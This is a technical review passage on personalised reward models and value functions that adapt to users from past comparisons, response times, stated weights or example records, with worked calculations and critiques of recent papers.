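The examples helped the models fit the training data, but in a way that had almost nothing to do with the users' tastes. On UF-P-2, Qwen's training accuracy was 48% without the examples and 97% with them, and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model went from 50% to nearly 100%. On new questions, their accuracy was only 53% and 52%.

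Wang and colleagues suspect that the models took a shortcut based on easily recognised content, such as which questions the user had asked before. For each training case, the researchers drew four comparisons from a pool of 100, which allows about 3.9 million different sets, so almost every case had its own set. A model could memorise which answer went with each set and score 97% in training without learning what anyone liked. The memorised answers would be useless for new questions. The researchers didn't trace this process inside the models, so the explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

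The low flip rate and the low test accuracy on UF-P-2 are partly the same finding. Suppose a model uses the choices properly in 7 cases out of 100 and guesses in the other 93. It will be right 53.5 times on average, and reversing the choices will change only 7 of those correct predictions, or 13%. The reversal test also shows that most of the correct predictions were lucky and did not come from reading the examples.

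### Two objections to the reversal test

An unchanged prediction can be correct, because nearly everyone prefers an accurate response to nonsense, whatever their past choices. To exclude such cases, Wang and colleagues kept a reversal only if at least one simulated user could have made the altered choices and every such user would prefer the other response. A model with no information about the user scored 49.9% on UF-P-2, so general quality did not help predict preferences there. The same kind of model scored 58% on UF-P-4, where general quality could account for some of the prompted models' correct predictions.

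A more serious limitation is that the models have only 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and they follow instructions poorly. When Wang and colleagues added a paragraph telling Qwen to attend to the labels, its flip rate rose from 6.83% to 8.98% on UF-P-2 but fell from 20.82% to 8.17% on UF-P-4. A larger model might well have followed the instruction.

Experiments on somewhat larger models partly support both sides. In Nam and colleagues' tests on UF-P-2, a reward model with 0.5 billion parameters reached 59.6% accuracy when given raw comparisons, and models with 7 or 8 billion reached only between 61% and 62%. The smallest model reached 69% when the prompt stated the user's preference in words. It could therefore recognise helpful and honest answers fairly well but had difficulty inferring the preference from the comparisons, and models about 15 times larger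 were only slightly better at this.

Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Personalized Alignment with Feedback History under Counterfactual Evaluation*, used a test similar to the reversal, varying the simulated feedback history so that either response could be the right one. Off-the-shelf language models struggled, but models of 7 to 8 billion parameters improved after fine-tuning.

Other results favour larger models. In the Chatbot Arena tests, adding selected comparisons to the prompt raised the accuracy of the 70-billion-parameter Llama judge by 5 points but did not improve the 3-billion-parameter one. *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (Rezk, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports that putting examples in the prompt worked better than guiding generation with a reward model once the language model had at least 3 billion parameters. At 7 billion, the advantage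 was about 3 points on ROUGE-1, which measures how many words an answer shares with a reference text. A model can score well on ROUGE-1 by imitating the examples, even if it cannot tell chosen responses from rejected ones.

All these models are much less capable than those of late 2026, so the results don't show how a large current model would respond to reversed choices. The suspected shortcut also arises when developers fine-tune a reward model on thousands of cases. A large model that only receives a prompt could not have memorised those cases, so if it failed the test, something else would have to explain the failure.

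### Writing the choices into the model's parameters

As a remedy, Wang and colleagues propose preference-aligned test-time training (P-TTT), which uses each comparison to change a few of the reward model's parameters before it scores anything new. The model then doesn't have to find the labels in the text.

Each layer of a transformer contains a block that turns its input into a long list of activations, k, and multiplies them by a matrix W. P-TTT adapts W in every sixth layer. For each past comparison, the model processes the chosen and rejected responses separately and records the activations at the last token of each, k⁺ and k⁻. It then makes this update:

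W ← W + η · v · (k⁺ − k⁻)ᵀ.

The step size η is 0.5 in the experiments. The vector v represents the direction of higher reward. It comes from applying a learned matrix to the weights that the reward model uses to convert its final internal state into a score.

When the model scores a new response with activations k, the update adds this to the block's output:

η · v · [(k⁺ − k⁻) · k].

The number in brackets is positive if the new response resembles the chosen response more than the rejected one, so the label determines a plus or minus sign in the calculation.

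Suppose the activations were scores for helpfulness and brevity. The user from the earlier example chose a response scoring (5, 6) over one scoring (8, 2), so k⁺ − k⁻ is (−3, 4). The expression in brackets is then −18 + 28 = 10 for a new response scoring (6, 7) and −27 + 12 = −15 for one scoring (9, 3), so the update favours the briefer response, as the user did.

In this simplified case, P-TTT moves the reward in the same direction as the single weight-fitting step worked by hand in the previous section, and it has the same flaw of favouring the less helpful of two equally brief responses. Training could prevent this in practice, because developers train the whole model so that, after the update, it predicts each user's further choices. This can shape the activations to separate the qualities on which users differ, much as Meta Reward Modeling trains its starting weights to work well after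 one step.

P-TTT also lacks a safeguard of Bradley–Terry fitting, whose steps shrink once the model predicts a choice confidently. A P-TTT step doesn't depend on how well the model already predicts the choice, so ten nearly identical comparisons move the parameters about ten times as far as one. The experiments used only four comparisons per user, so they could hardly show whether this causes problems for users with long histories.

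Because the update has a simple formula, the model doesn't need backpropagation, the compute-intensive procedure that normally calculates parameter changes. It can also drop the examples from its input after the update. Keeping them changed accuracy by less than half a point on every dataset. Scoring a batch of 32 cases took 2.4 to 4.7 seconds, 1.7 to 1.8 times as fast as prompting with raw comparisons and 6 to 10 times as fast as fine-tuning for each user.

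### Accuracy against the other methods

P-TTT's average flip rate was 77.81%. The next table gives its accuracy on new questions alongside the alternatives that Wang and colleagues retrained. Each cell shows the result for the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, then for the 1-billion-parameter Llama model:

| Method | UF-P-2 | UF-P-4 | PersonalLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| No personalisation | 49.9 / 49.9% | 58.4 / 58.5% | 48.8 / 50.0% |
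| Raw comparisons in the prompt | 53.3 / 51.9% | 60.5 / 60.1% | 51.1 / 56.0% |
| PLUS | 51.8 / 51.4% | 58.9 / 58.7% | 50.7 / 50.8% |
| GPO | 50.5 / 50.8% | 55.4 / 56.6% | 50.3 / 50.1% |
| VPL | 50.2 / 50.2% | 57.7 / 58.6% | 50.1 / 50.0% |
| Swap-guided embeddings | 52.7 / 50.6% | 58.8 / 59.2% | 50.2 / 50.1% |
| Meta Reward Modeling | 69.6 / 70.7% | 59.4 / 62.3% | 58.2 / 57.4% |
| P-TTT | 75.4 / 74.5% | 64.0 / 64.6% | 61.3 / 62.5% |

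The two methods that use each choice to update parameters took the top two places in five of the six comparisons. On UF-P-2 with Qwen, Meta Reward Modeling scored 16 points more than the prompted model, and P-TTT added another 6. Most of P-TTT's gain over the prompted model therefore came from fitting parameters to the choices, which both methods do. GPO attaches each score to its response but did no better than chance on UF-P-2, so keeping the label next to the response is not enough.

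Removing either of P-TTT's two main components undid much of the gain. Replacing the update with one designed for next-token prediction lowered Qwen's accuracy on UF-P-2 from 75.4% to 50.1%. Updating and applying the parameters at every token, instead of only the last one, lowered it from 75.4% to 59.5%.

The low scores for PLUS call for caution because Nam and colleagues reported 69.4% on UF-P-2 with the same 0.5-billion-parameter reward model. The two teams built the dataset differently. A model with no information about the user scored 58.1% on one version and 49.9% on the other, and the earlier version had more training cases (about 10,000, compared with 7,516). PLUS also depends on reinforcement learning, which Nam and colleagues say is sensitive to settings such as the learning rate. The table is good evidence that P-TTT works on these datasets, but weaker evidence of how far PLUS trails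 it.

All the users in the table are simulated, and the test users on UF-P-2 and UF-P-4 are of the same two or four types as the training users. Sorting people into two known types is much easier than predicting the preferences of someone with a new combination of tastes. PersonalLLM is closer to the harder task because 20 of its 120 test users are new. P-TTT's lead over the unpersonalised model there was 12 to 13 points, half its lead on UF-P-2.

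### What the theorem guarantees

Wang and colleagues prove that P-TTT must respond to the labels. Let M be the model's margin for any new pair, meaning the score of response A minus the score of response B, and let ΔM be the change in the margin caused by the user's comparisons. If the user had made the opposite choice in every comparison, then

ΔM(reversed) = −ΔM(original).

The proof follows from the total change to W, which is η · v times the sum of the differences k⁺ − k⁻. Swapping the labels reverses the sign of every difference but leaves the new responses' activations the same, so the change in the margin also reverses sign. The result holds exactly for a model with a single adapted block, which is simpler than the models in the experiments.

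A reward model can respond to the labels in a user's past comparisons and still make the same prediction when those labels are reversed. Suppose the model scores response A 3 points above response B before it reads the comparisons, and 4 points above after. If reversing the labels lowers the margin to 2, the model still picks response A.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the update is correct. A method that added up differences in the number of commas would satisfy it. Suppose the margin starts at 0 and the user would prefer A, but the model has picked up an irrelevant difference between the past responses, so the update changes the margin to −2. For a user with the reversed comparisons, who would prefer B, the update would change it to +2. The model would be wrong about both users, even though the theorem holds.

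A second theorem comes closer to showing that the scores are correct, but it assumes most of what it would need to prove. It shows that a new response's score rises if the response resembles one the user chose, provided that the effects of all the other past responses cancel out. The user may still not like the new response if it lacks the quality that made them choose the old one. For example, if a user picked a short, friendly answer because it was friendly, the update would still reward a curt answer for being short.

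## What choices reveal about how strongly a user cares

The size of a user's weights reflects how strongly they care. Multiplying all the weights by ten changes none of the user's rankings, but it makes their choices more consistent. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a user with weights of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on brevity chooses the first of the two earlier responses 71% of the time. With weights of 7 and 3, they choose it 99.99% of the time.

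*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) argues that a model cannot learn a new user's reward from choices between two options given in its input. The paper calls such adaptation "fundamentally impossible", even with unlimited data and an expressive transformer. Its theorem holds for the small model it analyses but doesn't support this broader claim.

### What the one-layer model computes

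The model is a transformer with a single layer of linear attention, a simplified version of the step in which a transformer combines information from different parts of its input. It works as follows:

1. The input lists the user's past comparisons. Each entry contains the differences between the two responses' features and a label of +1 or −1 for the choice. The features are known and the same for all users.
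2. The layer multiplies each difference by its label and averages the results. This gives m, the average of the chosen response's features minus the rejected one's.
3. For a new pair with feature differences q, the model predicts a choice probability of σ(m · Uq). Training sets the matrix U once, for all users.

Reversing every choice reverses the sign of m, so this model would pass the reversal test. Apart from scale, m is also the first step of the weight-fitting update worked by hand earlier, starting from weights of zero, and the model takes no further steps.

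With unlimited examples, m settles at

μ(θ) = E[tanh(x · θ / 2) x],

where θ is the user's true weights, x is the feature difference for a random pair, and tanh is a curve that rises from −1 to 1 and flattens at both ends. To predict every probability correctly, U would have to turn μ(θ) back into θ for every user. A fixed matrix can only stretch, rotate and mix the numbers in μ(θ), so it can't undo the flattening.

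The proof uses a single feature that always differs by 1 between the two responses. The average is then tanh(θ/2). For a population in which this average is spread evenly between −1 and 1, the best U is about 2.6. (The published proof misplaces a factor of 2 when it bounds U, but the conclusion stands.) The model's predictions are then:

| User's weight | Average m | True chance of choosing the better response | Model's prediction |
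|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 73% | 77% |
| 2 | 0.76 | 88% | 88% |
| 4 | 0.96 | 98% | 92% |
| 8 | 0.999 | 99.97% | 93% |

More examples won't correct these errors. The model still identifies the more likely choice for every user here, and its only errors are in the probabilities. The users whose probabilities it gets wrong also belong to the training population, so the theorem is not specifically about unfamiliar users.

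### The choices still determine the weights

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) calls a model of choice identifiable if unlimited choices generated by it contain enough information to recover an equivalent reward. The definition doesn't depend on which algorithm recovers the reward, a point that Sun and colleagues' reading overlooks.

The Bradley–Terry model passes this test if the features have full rank, meaning that no weighted combination of them is always equal for both responses in a pair. Sun and colleagues assume this themselves. The average μ(θ) is the gradient of

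G(θ) = E[2 log cosh(x · θ / 2)],

which is strictly convex when the features have full rank. The gradient of a strictly convex function never takes the same value at two different points, so two users with different weights can't have the same average.

A direct calculation confirms this. For weights θ and θ′, let a = x · θ and b = x · θ′ be the two users' reward differences for the same pair. Then

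(θ − θ′) · (μ(θ) − μ(θ′)) = E[(a − b)(tanh(a/2) − tanh(b/2))].

Because tanh is strictly increasing, the two factors on the right have the same sign. Full rank ensures that a and b differ for at least one pair, so the right side is positive. If the averages were equal, the left side would be zero, so the averages must differ.

Suppose a user has weights of 4 on helpfulness and 2 on brevity, and each pair of responses differs by one point on one of these qualities, chosen at random. Over many choices, the average difference in scores, chosen minus rejected, approaches (0.482, 0.381). Doubling each number to get m and applying ln((1 + m)/(1 − m)), which undoes the tanh curve, recovers the weights of 4 and 2.

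A decoder that multiplies both numbers by the same constant gets some of this user's choices wrong. If one response is 3 points less helpful and 4 points briefer than another, the user would pick it only 2% of the time, because the reward difference is −12 + 8 = −4. The decoder calculates a positive difference, −3 × 0.482 + 4 × 0.381 = 0.08, and predicts that the user will pick it. A fixed decoder can therefore get choices wrong as well as probabilities, even when the average contains enough information to predict both correctly.

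Adding layers lets the transformer take more than one step. For the single-feature user with a weight of 4, the estimate is 2.51 after the first step and 2.80 after a second step of the same size, and it approaches 4 with further steps. *Transformers as Statisticians* (2023) proves that a multi-layer transformer can perform logistic regression on binary labels in its input, with an error proportional to the number of features divided by the number of examples. This contradicts the claim that expressive transformers can't adapt from choices. The proof assumes Gaussian features and weights of limited size, and shows only that such a transformer exists.

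*Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (Zhang and Cao, 2026) shows that a single trained attention layer, applied repeatedly, carries out successive gradient steps on the examples. The labels contain no noise, so the method recovers the ratios between the weights but not their overall size.

### Firm preferences, few examples and the wrong noise

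Under the Bradley–Terry model, we can infer how strongly a user prefers A to B only if they sometimes pick B. If they pick A 73% of the time, the reward difference is 1. If they always pick A, it could be any large number. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves more generally that unlimited comparisons with Bradley–Terry noise reveal the sizes of reward differences, while noiseless ones reveal only the order of the rewards. Sun and colleagues' statement that choices encode only the sign of a reward difference is therefore true of noiseless choices, but not of the Bradley–Terry choices they assume.

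Noiseless choices can determine the ratios between a user's weights if the features vary enough. But if each feature is either present or absent, users with weights (0.7, 0.3) and (0.9, 0.1) make the same choice from every pair of options.

Real users fall between these extremes, and the strength of a firm preference is harder to estimate. The information a choice gives about strength is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing one of the responses. This is 0.25 when the user is indifferent and 0.0025 when the rewards differ by 6, so a choice with that difference gives about a hundredth as much information.

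With few comparisons, some set of weights may predict every observed choice. Doubling those weights then always improves the Bradley–Terry fit, so the fit has no finite answer. *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate* (Candès and Sur, 2018) shows that, with many Gaussian features, a finite fit needs about two comparisons per feature even if choices are unrelated to the features, and more if preferences are stronger. By this rule, 32 features need at least about 64 comparisons. A penalty on large weights gives a finite answer with fewer comparisons, but the estimated strength of preference then depends heavily on the penalty.

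The overall size of the weights often doesn't matter. For example, best-of-n sampling selects the same response if all the weights double. Size does matter when developers train a policy with a penalty for drifting from the original model, because doubling the reward has the same effect as halving the penalty. Size also affects how well calibrated the predicted probabilities are.

A wrong noise model is more dangerous, since even unlimited data won't fix it. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer point out in *Time will tell* (2021) that noisy choices reveal preferences only under some assumption about the noise. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) considers people who don't attend equally to every comparison and fall back on defaults, such as choosing the more concise answer. Suppose a user would prefer a detailed answer by 2 points after careful reading, but gives the comparison only a fifth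 of their attention and has a default pull of 0.6 towards the shorter answer. Limited attention reduces the 2 points to 0.4, so the net difference is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 and the user chooses the shorter answer slightly more often. A Bradley–Terry model can fit those choices perfectly and still reverse the user's considered ranking.

Some violations of the Bradley–Terry model can be detected. If a user picks A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, the model implies that they will pick A over C 88% of the time. Uneven attention generally breaks this pattern, but checking for it requires users to answer the same questions repeatedly, which few would do.

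The average m is fairly robust to the wrong noise curve. Plan and Vershynin (2012), in *Robust 1-bit compressed sensing and sparse logistic regression*, prove that with independent Gaussian features, this kind of average recovers the ratios between weights even when the curve is unknown, as long as choices tend to favour the higher reward. The average can't recover the overall size of the weights, because a steeper noise curve has the same effect on choices as larger weights. Text features may not be Gaussian, so the guarantee may not apply to language models.

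### Deriving strength from response time

Sun and colleagues' remedy is to record how long each choice takes. They rely on the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which a person accumulates noisy evidence until it favours one option clearly enough. After time τ, the evidence is

S(τ) = Δτ + B(τ),

where Δ is the reward difference between the two responses and B is random noise that averages zero. The person chooses the first response if S reaches ½ and the second if it reaches −½. A larger reward difference makes the evidence drift faster, so decisions are quicker and more consistent. As *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) notes, the model reduces exactly to Bradley–Terry if one ignores the times.

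Let z be +1 or −1 for the choice and t the time it takes. The evidence at the moment of choice is z/2, so its average is E[z]/2. Since the noise averages zero at that moment too, the average evidence also equals Δ · E[t]. Setting the two equal gives

Δ = ½ · E[z] / E[t].

The model's formulas for the average choice, tanh(Δ/2), and the average time, tanh(Δ/2)/(2Δ), confirm this:

| Reward difference | Chance of choosing the better response | Average choice | Average time | Half the ratio |
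|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.245 | 0.245 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.762 | 0.190 | 2 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.995 | 0.083 | 6 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 0.999 | 0.062 | 8 |

Time helps most in the last two rows. Distinguishing 99.8% from 99.97% takes thousands of choices, but the average times differ by a quarter.

Sun and colleagues replace each choice in the model's input with the ratio of average choice to average response time. This ratio is proportional to the reward difference, so it doesn't flatten as the difference grows, and a single fixed matrix can decode every user's weights.

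Relying on averages is a serious practical drawback because, for each pair, the method needs several people with the same weights to answer the same question. Averaging the ratios from individual answers overstates the difference, giving about 0.91 instead of 0.5 and 3.36 instead of 2. With enough like-minded people, the choices alone would reveal most differences. For example, if 88% of them pick the first response, the reward difference is 2, so response times add the most information when nearly everyone agrees.

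*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) derives a function of a single response time that, multiplied by the choice, equals the reward difference on average, so the method doesn't need repeated answers from the same person. The paper applies it to anonymous raters who each answer once. Their pooled choices alone can't reveal the average preference. If half the raters prefer the first of two answers by 4 and half prefer the second by 1, the average difference is 1.5 and about 63% choose the first. If every rater prefers the first answer by 0.5, about 62% choose it. Response times help tell these two groups apart because raters with strong preferences tend to answer faster.

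Both methods assume that everyone needs the same amount of evidence to decide. Suppose a cautious user has a reward difference of 1 and waits until the evidence reaches 1, while a hasty user has a difference of 2 and stops at ½. Both choose the better response 88% of the time, but the cautious user takes four times as long. The formula above gives the cautious user a reward difference of 0.5 instead of 1. This error leaves each user's rankings unchanged because it multiplies all their reward differences by the same number, but it distorts comparisons between users, including those in a shared model's training data.

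### Results for simulated users and food choices

Sun and colleagues first tested the method on simulated users who followed the drift-diffusion model. The training users' weights came from two clusters, and the unfamiliar users' from a third. The table shows how often two models predicted the users' choices. GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, is tiny by current standards.

| Model | Users | Choices only | With response time |
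|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer attention | Familiar | 93.6% | 87.8% |
| One-layer attention | Unfamiliar | 78.3% | 89.1% |
| GPT-2 | Familiar | 92.5% | 90.5% |
| GPT-2 | Unfamiliar | 69.4% | 87.5% |

Response time greatly improved accuracy for unfamiliar users but reduced it for familiar ones. Sun and colleagues attribute the poor results without response times to the limits of binary choices. But GPT-2 lost more accuracy on unfamiliar users than the one-layer model did, even though the theorem covers only the one-layer model. GPT-2 may have learned to recognise the two training clusters instead of learning a general way to infer weights. Choices averaged over several people also carry information about strength, and the paper doesn't make clear whether the models without times received them. If they didn't, the comparison may also favour response time.

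The second test used data from 42 people who chose between pairs of foods and received one food at random from the pair they chose. Sun and colleagues treated a small group of participants as one new user and trained GPT-2 on the others. With 16 example choices, using response times raised accuracy for the new group from 63.1% to 70.5%. With four examples, accuracy rose only from 58.1% to 60.5%. For participants included in training, it rose from 67.5% to 71.0% with 16 examples.

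These participants had already rated every food from −10 to 10, and the model's features came from those ratings, so the model only had to learn how each group combined known tastes. Inferring what someone likes in written answers is a larger task.

*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) reports that adding response times helped a system find a person's favourite option in simulations based on three sets of human data. The researchers fitted a drift-diffusion model to each participant and then generated new choices from it. The result shows that response times are useful if people behave as the model assumes, but simulations from the model can't establish that people behave that way.

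### Signals of strength in text comparisons

Comparing two written answers requires reading them, so a slow choice may reflect long answers instead of a weak preference. Reading time still carries some information. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) tracked mouse movements as people compared responses. Longer reading times were associated with lower agreement between annotators, but rereading, which also takes time, was associated with higher agreement.

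*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) tested several signals of preference strength on MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared language models' responses. For response time, the method sorts each annotator's comparisons from fastest to slowest, then trains a reward model to give larger reward differences to the faster ones. Because it uses only the order within each annotator's comparisons, differences in overall speed between annotators don't affect training. In simulations with artificial response times, the method matched ordinary Bradley–Terry training with 61 to 83% of the data.

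Response time didn't help on MultiPref. Kaufmann and colleagues suspect that the recorded times were too long because annotators also had to rate the strength of their preference, judge separate qualities and write justifications. Agreement among the four annotators of each pair worked better, raising the reward model's RewardBench 2 score by 3.0 points. But agreement measures how widely people share a preference, so it can't be used to infer how strongly one user holds it.

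Users can state directly how strongly they prefer an option. Annotators' labels of "slight" or "clear" preference raised the score by only 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant. With only two levels, most comparisons are tied in strength, and people may use the words differently. Numerical ratings allow finer distinctions, but *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* warns that ratings and sliders often complicate the interface and require more thought from users.

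Kaufmann and colleagues did not test the written justifications as a signal. In principle, reasons and edits can show which quality mattered, which response time cannot. In the hand-worked example, a note reading "too long" would have prevented the mistaken negative weight on helpfulness, as would an edit that shortened the rejected response but kept its content. Neither would show how many points of helpfulness the user would give up for a shorter answer.

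## Value functions that adapt from examples in the context

A personal reward can rank finished answers, but guiding an answer that the policy is still writing requires a value function for the same user. That function's predictions depend on the user's weights for the objectives and on how the policy will continue the answer. Applying new weights takes one line of arithmetic, but the policy may also need to continue differently under them.

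### Old predictions with new weights

A value function that predicts one number per objective can serve any user with linear weights, as long as the policy stays fixed. Successor features extend this idea to tasks with rewards at many steps. *Is Per-Agent Policy Composition Safe?* (2026), which applies them to teams of agents, defines them as

ψ_π(s, a) = E[φ(s₀, a₀) + γ · φ(s₁, a₁) + γ² · φ(s₂, a₂) + …], starting from s₀ = s and a₀ = a.

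Here, s is the current situation, a is the next action, and φ lists the features of each step. The expectation is over what policy π does afterwards, and γ, a number just below 1, makes later steps count for less. If a user's reward for each step is w · φ, the action's value to that user is w · ψ_π(s, a).

When a reward model scores text only at the end, the successor features of a half-written answer are the average features of the finished answers it could become. The reward-feature model scores a finished answer as a weighted sum of 32 features, with weights fitted to each user. In principle, a value function that predicted those features from a half-written answer could use a new user's weights as soon as they were fitted.

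This works only for the policy that the predictions describe. Suppose an assistant can open an answer in two ways, L and R. After L, the stored policy writes a long explanation that scores (6, 0) on helpfulness and brevity, although it could stop early and score (0, 9). After R, it ends at (3, 3). For a user who cares only about brevity, with weights (0, 1), the stored predictions give L a value of 0 and R a value of 3. The system therefore picks R, and the user misses the answer that would score 9 by stopping early after L.

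The predictions correctly describe the stored policy, which never takes the short ending, but they are misleading here because this user needs a different policy. Every user with a weight below 0.5 on helpfulness likewise gets R, although L with the right ending would suit them better.

Generalised policy improvement reduces the problem by storing several policies and judging each action by whichever of them would continue best for this user:

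chosen action = argmax over a of [max over i of w · ψᵢ(s, a)].

Suppose a second stored policy takes the short ending after L and also ends at (3, 3) after R. The choice now comes out as follows:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| First stored policy | (6, 0) | (3, 3) |
| Second stored policy | (0, 9) | (3, 3) |
| Best value for weights (0, 1) | 9 | 3 |
| Best value for weights (0.5, 0.5) | 4.5 | 3 |
| Best value for weights (1, 0) | 6 | 3 |

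The system recalculates at every step, so after choosing L for the first of these users, it continues to the short ending.

*Full-Gradient Successor Feature Learning for Multi-Task Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the combined policy does at least as well as every stored policy when predictions are accurate. It can do better than all of them because it may follow a different one at each step, but it may still fall short of the best possible policy. For example, if a third ending after L scored (5, 5), a user with equal weights would want it, but neither stored policy would lead there. Prediction errors also matter more, because taking the largest of several estimates favours any that are too high.

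The repair leaves users who need some of each quality worse off. R is now a compromise that does not score highest under any linear weights, so these users will no longer get it.

### Predicting a new policy for each reward

Chen, Hung and colleagues (2026), in *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, point out that successor features require someone to choose the features in advance and don't directly yield the best policy for a new reward. Forward-backward representations address both limits by learning the features and training a family of policies, each labelled by a vector z.

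The method trains two networks, F and B. The product F(s, a, z) · B(s′) estimates how much time policy z will spend in situation s′ after taking action a in situation s, relative to how common s′ is in the stored data. Multiplying by the reward in s′ and averaging over the stored situations gives the value of the action:

Q(s, a, z) = F(s, a, z) · z, where z = E[B(s′) · R(s′)].

The policy takes the action with the highest Q. Because F receives z as an input, a new reward changes both how outcomes are scored and which continuation F predicts. For the user who wants only brevity, a well-trained F would predict the short ending after L and give it a value of 9.

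For a user who states weights w on several objectives, the reward is w · r, and the formula for z simplifies to

z = H w, where H = E[B(s′) r(s′)ᵀ].

The system calculates the matrix H once from stored experience, then multiplies it by each user's weights to produce a vector z. With two objectives, all these vectors lie in a single plane of a much larger space. Chen and colleagues found that training only on these vectors gave the agent too little variety. They therefore calculate z from small random batches of experience during training, so that sampling noise spreads the vectors around the useful region. They also add a loss based on the rewards the agent observes.

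The experiments tested MORL-FB on simulated robots with two to five objectives, such as speed and energy use. Each algorithm had 3 million steps of experience. MORL-FB had the best or nearly the best hypervolume on every task. Its average return under the weights given to the policy was also the best or nearly the best, which is some evidence of controllability. The original forward-backward method almost never beat it.

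Two further tests are relevant to new users. In the first, training covered only equal weights and weights that put everything on one objective. MORL-FB lost little performance on other weights, while the two strongest competing methods lost much more. In the second, MORL-FB learned to control a hopping robot with two objectives, then responded to added rewards for jump height and vertical speed without retraining. This was possible because calculating z requires only the new rewards for stored situations.

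The simulated users were randomly drawn weights, so the experiments don't test whether the method can infer what someone wants. However, the formula for z accepts any reward. A developer could fit a personal reward to a user's comparisons, apply it to stored situations and calculate z from the results. Any mistake in the personal reward would carry over to the values and the policy.

A policy can also accept stated objective weights in words. In *Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) train a robot controller that accepts numbers or phrases such as "run aggressively". They generated the training phrases from the numerical weights using fixed templates, so the phrases contain no more information about a person than the numbers do. Adapting the controller to a new robot takes further training on a few recorded runs.

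### Example videos that show progress

Other value functions take examples as input and need no parameter updates for a new case. The earliest one discussed here, Generative Value Learning, estimates how far a robot has progressed through a task. *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners* (Ma, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) describes the method. It uses Gemini 1.5 Pro, a general-purpose model that accepts video, with no additional training.

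The method defines value as the share of the task already done. In an expert's video of T frames, frame t has the value

V(frame t) = t / T.

This matches the expected future reward only for certain choices of reward, but it puts every task on a common scale. The system samples 30 frames from a video, shuffles them and asks the model for a percentage for each. It gives the model the first frame separately, because many videos look equally plausible in reverse. The context can also include other videos, with their frames shuffled and labeled with the correct percentages.

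The frames are shuffled because, when they arrived in order, the model produced steadily rising percentages whether or not the robot succeeded. Showing one frame at a time didn't work either. On one large robot dataset, the rank correlation between the model's percentages and the true order of the frames was −0.08 for single frames and 0.74 for the full method.

Examples helped most on hard tasks. Ma and colleagues used 500 videos of 250 household tasks for two-armed robots, such as folding a dress. Without examples, the median correlation was 0.12, and the correlation was positive for just over 60% of videos. With one example of the same task, the median rose to 0.37 and the correlation was positive for 90% of videos. On 13 tasks with more data, accuracy kept improving as they added examples, up to the maximum of five they tried. Videos of people doing the task also helped.

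They then used the values to train real robots, giving more weight to recorded actions that were followed by a jump in progress. Success rates rose on four of seven tasks, stayed the same on one and fell on two. The two tasks with lower success rates also had the lowest correlations, 0.09 and 0.19, and the camera couldn't show progress clearly in either. With ten trials per task, differences of one or two successes could be due to chance.

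The examples show what finishing the task looks like, which is the same for everyone. If one owner wants a dress folded quickly and another wants it folded without creases, each could supply a video of their preferred method. The percentages would still record only how far along the task was in each video, not that either owner would be unhappy with the other's method.

### A policy's record of successes

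Training a language model with reinforcement learning usually requires a value function that keeps up with the policy as it improves. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *V0*, avoid repeated retraining by describing the current policy in the context. The context is a list of 256 prompts that the policy has attempted, each marked 1 for success or 0 for failure. For a new prompt x, the model predicts the chance of success before the policy writes anything:

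V₀(x, C) ≈ P(success on x | C), where C is the policy's record.

A frozen 0.6-billion-parameter model converts each prompt into an embedding, which a small trainable adapter compresses into a row of features. TabPFN, a frozen model pre-trained to predict missing labels in small tables, then treats the 256 results as labelled rows and the new prompt as an unlabelled one.

The training data came from three models of 1.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters as they learned mathematics. Zhang and colleagues saved about 247 versions of each model and measured success by averaging ten attempts per prompt. They had to guard against another shortcut. A value model can lower its training loss simply by noticing that a policy usually succeeds, whatever the new prompt says. They therefore combined ordinary probability training with a ranking loss:

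loss = 0.25 · [−log σ(s(x₁, C) − s(x₂, C))] + 0.75 · (cross-entropy loss).

The score s is the prediction before the sigmoid function turns it into a probability. The policy succeeds on x₁ and fails on x₂. Adding the same number to both scores doesn't change the ranking term, so estimating the policy's overall strength can't reduce that term.

Zhang and colleagues measured how often V0 gave a higher prediction to a prompt the policy could solve than to one it couldn't. In the strictest test, which used prompts that had never appeared in training, V0 did so 69 to 71% of the time, compared with 51 to 56% for an ordinary value model continually retrained alongside the policy. In an easier test that allowed prompts from earlier in training, V0 reached 88 to 91%, so much of that accuracy evidently depended on familiar prompts.

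A separate measure resembles the reversal test for reward models. It keeps the prompt the same, changes the record in the context and checks whether V0 predicts which version of the policy will do better. V0 was right 80 to 90% of the time on new prompts, so its predictions do respond to the context.

Neither measure shows that V0 learned which prompts suit which policy. A formula that subtracted each prompt's general difficulty from each policy's general ability could do well on both. A personalised value function could fail in a similar way by learning that a user rates everything generously and that some answers please nearly everyone, but not what that user in particular likes.

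V0 also includes a rare example of a trade-off in the context. When choosing among several language models for a prompt, an operator may care about both accuracy and cost. Zhang and colleagues replace each success label r with

β · r + (1 − β) · (1 − cost),

where cost runs from 0 to 1 and the operator sets β. With β = 0.8, an expensive success (cost 0.9) counts as 0.82 and a cheap failure (cost 0.1) as 0.18. With β = 0.3, they count as 0.37 and 0.63, so the system leans towards cheaper models. Changing β requires new labels but no retraining, and across 12 benchmarks the method offered better combinations of accuracy and cost than earlier routing methods.

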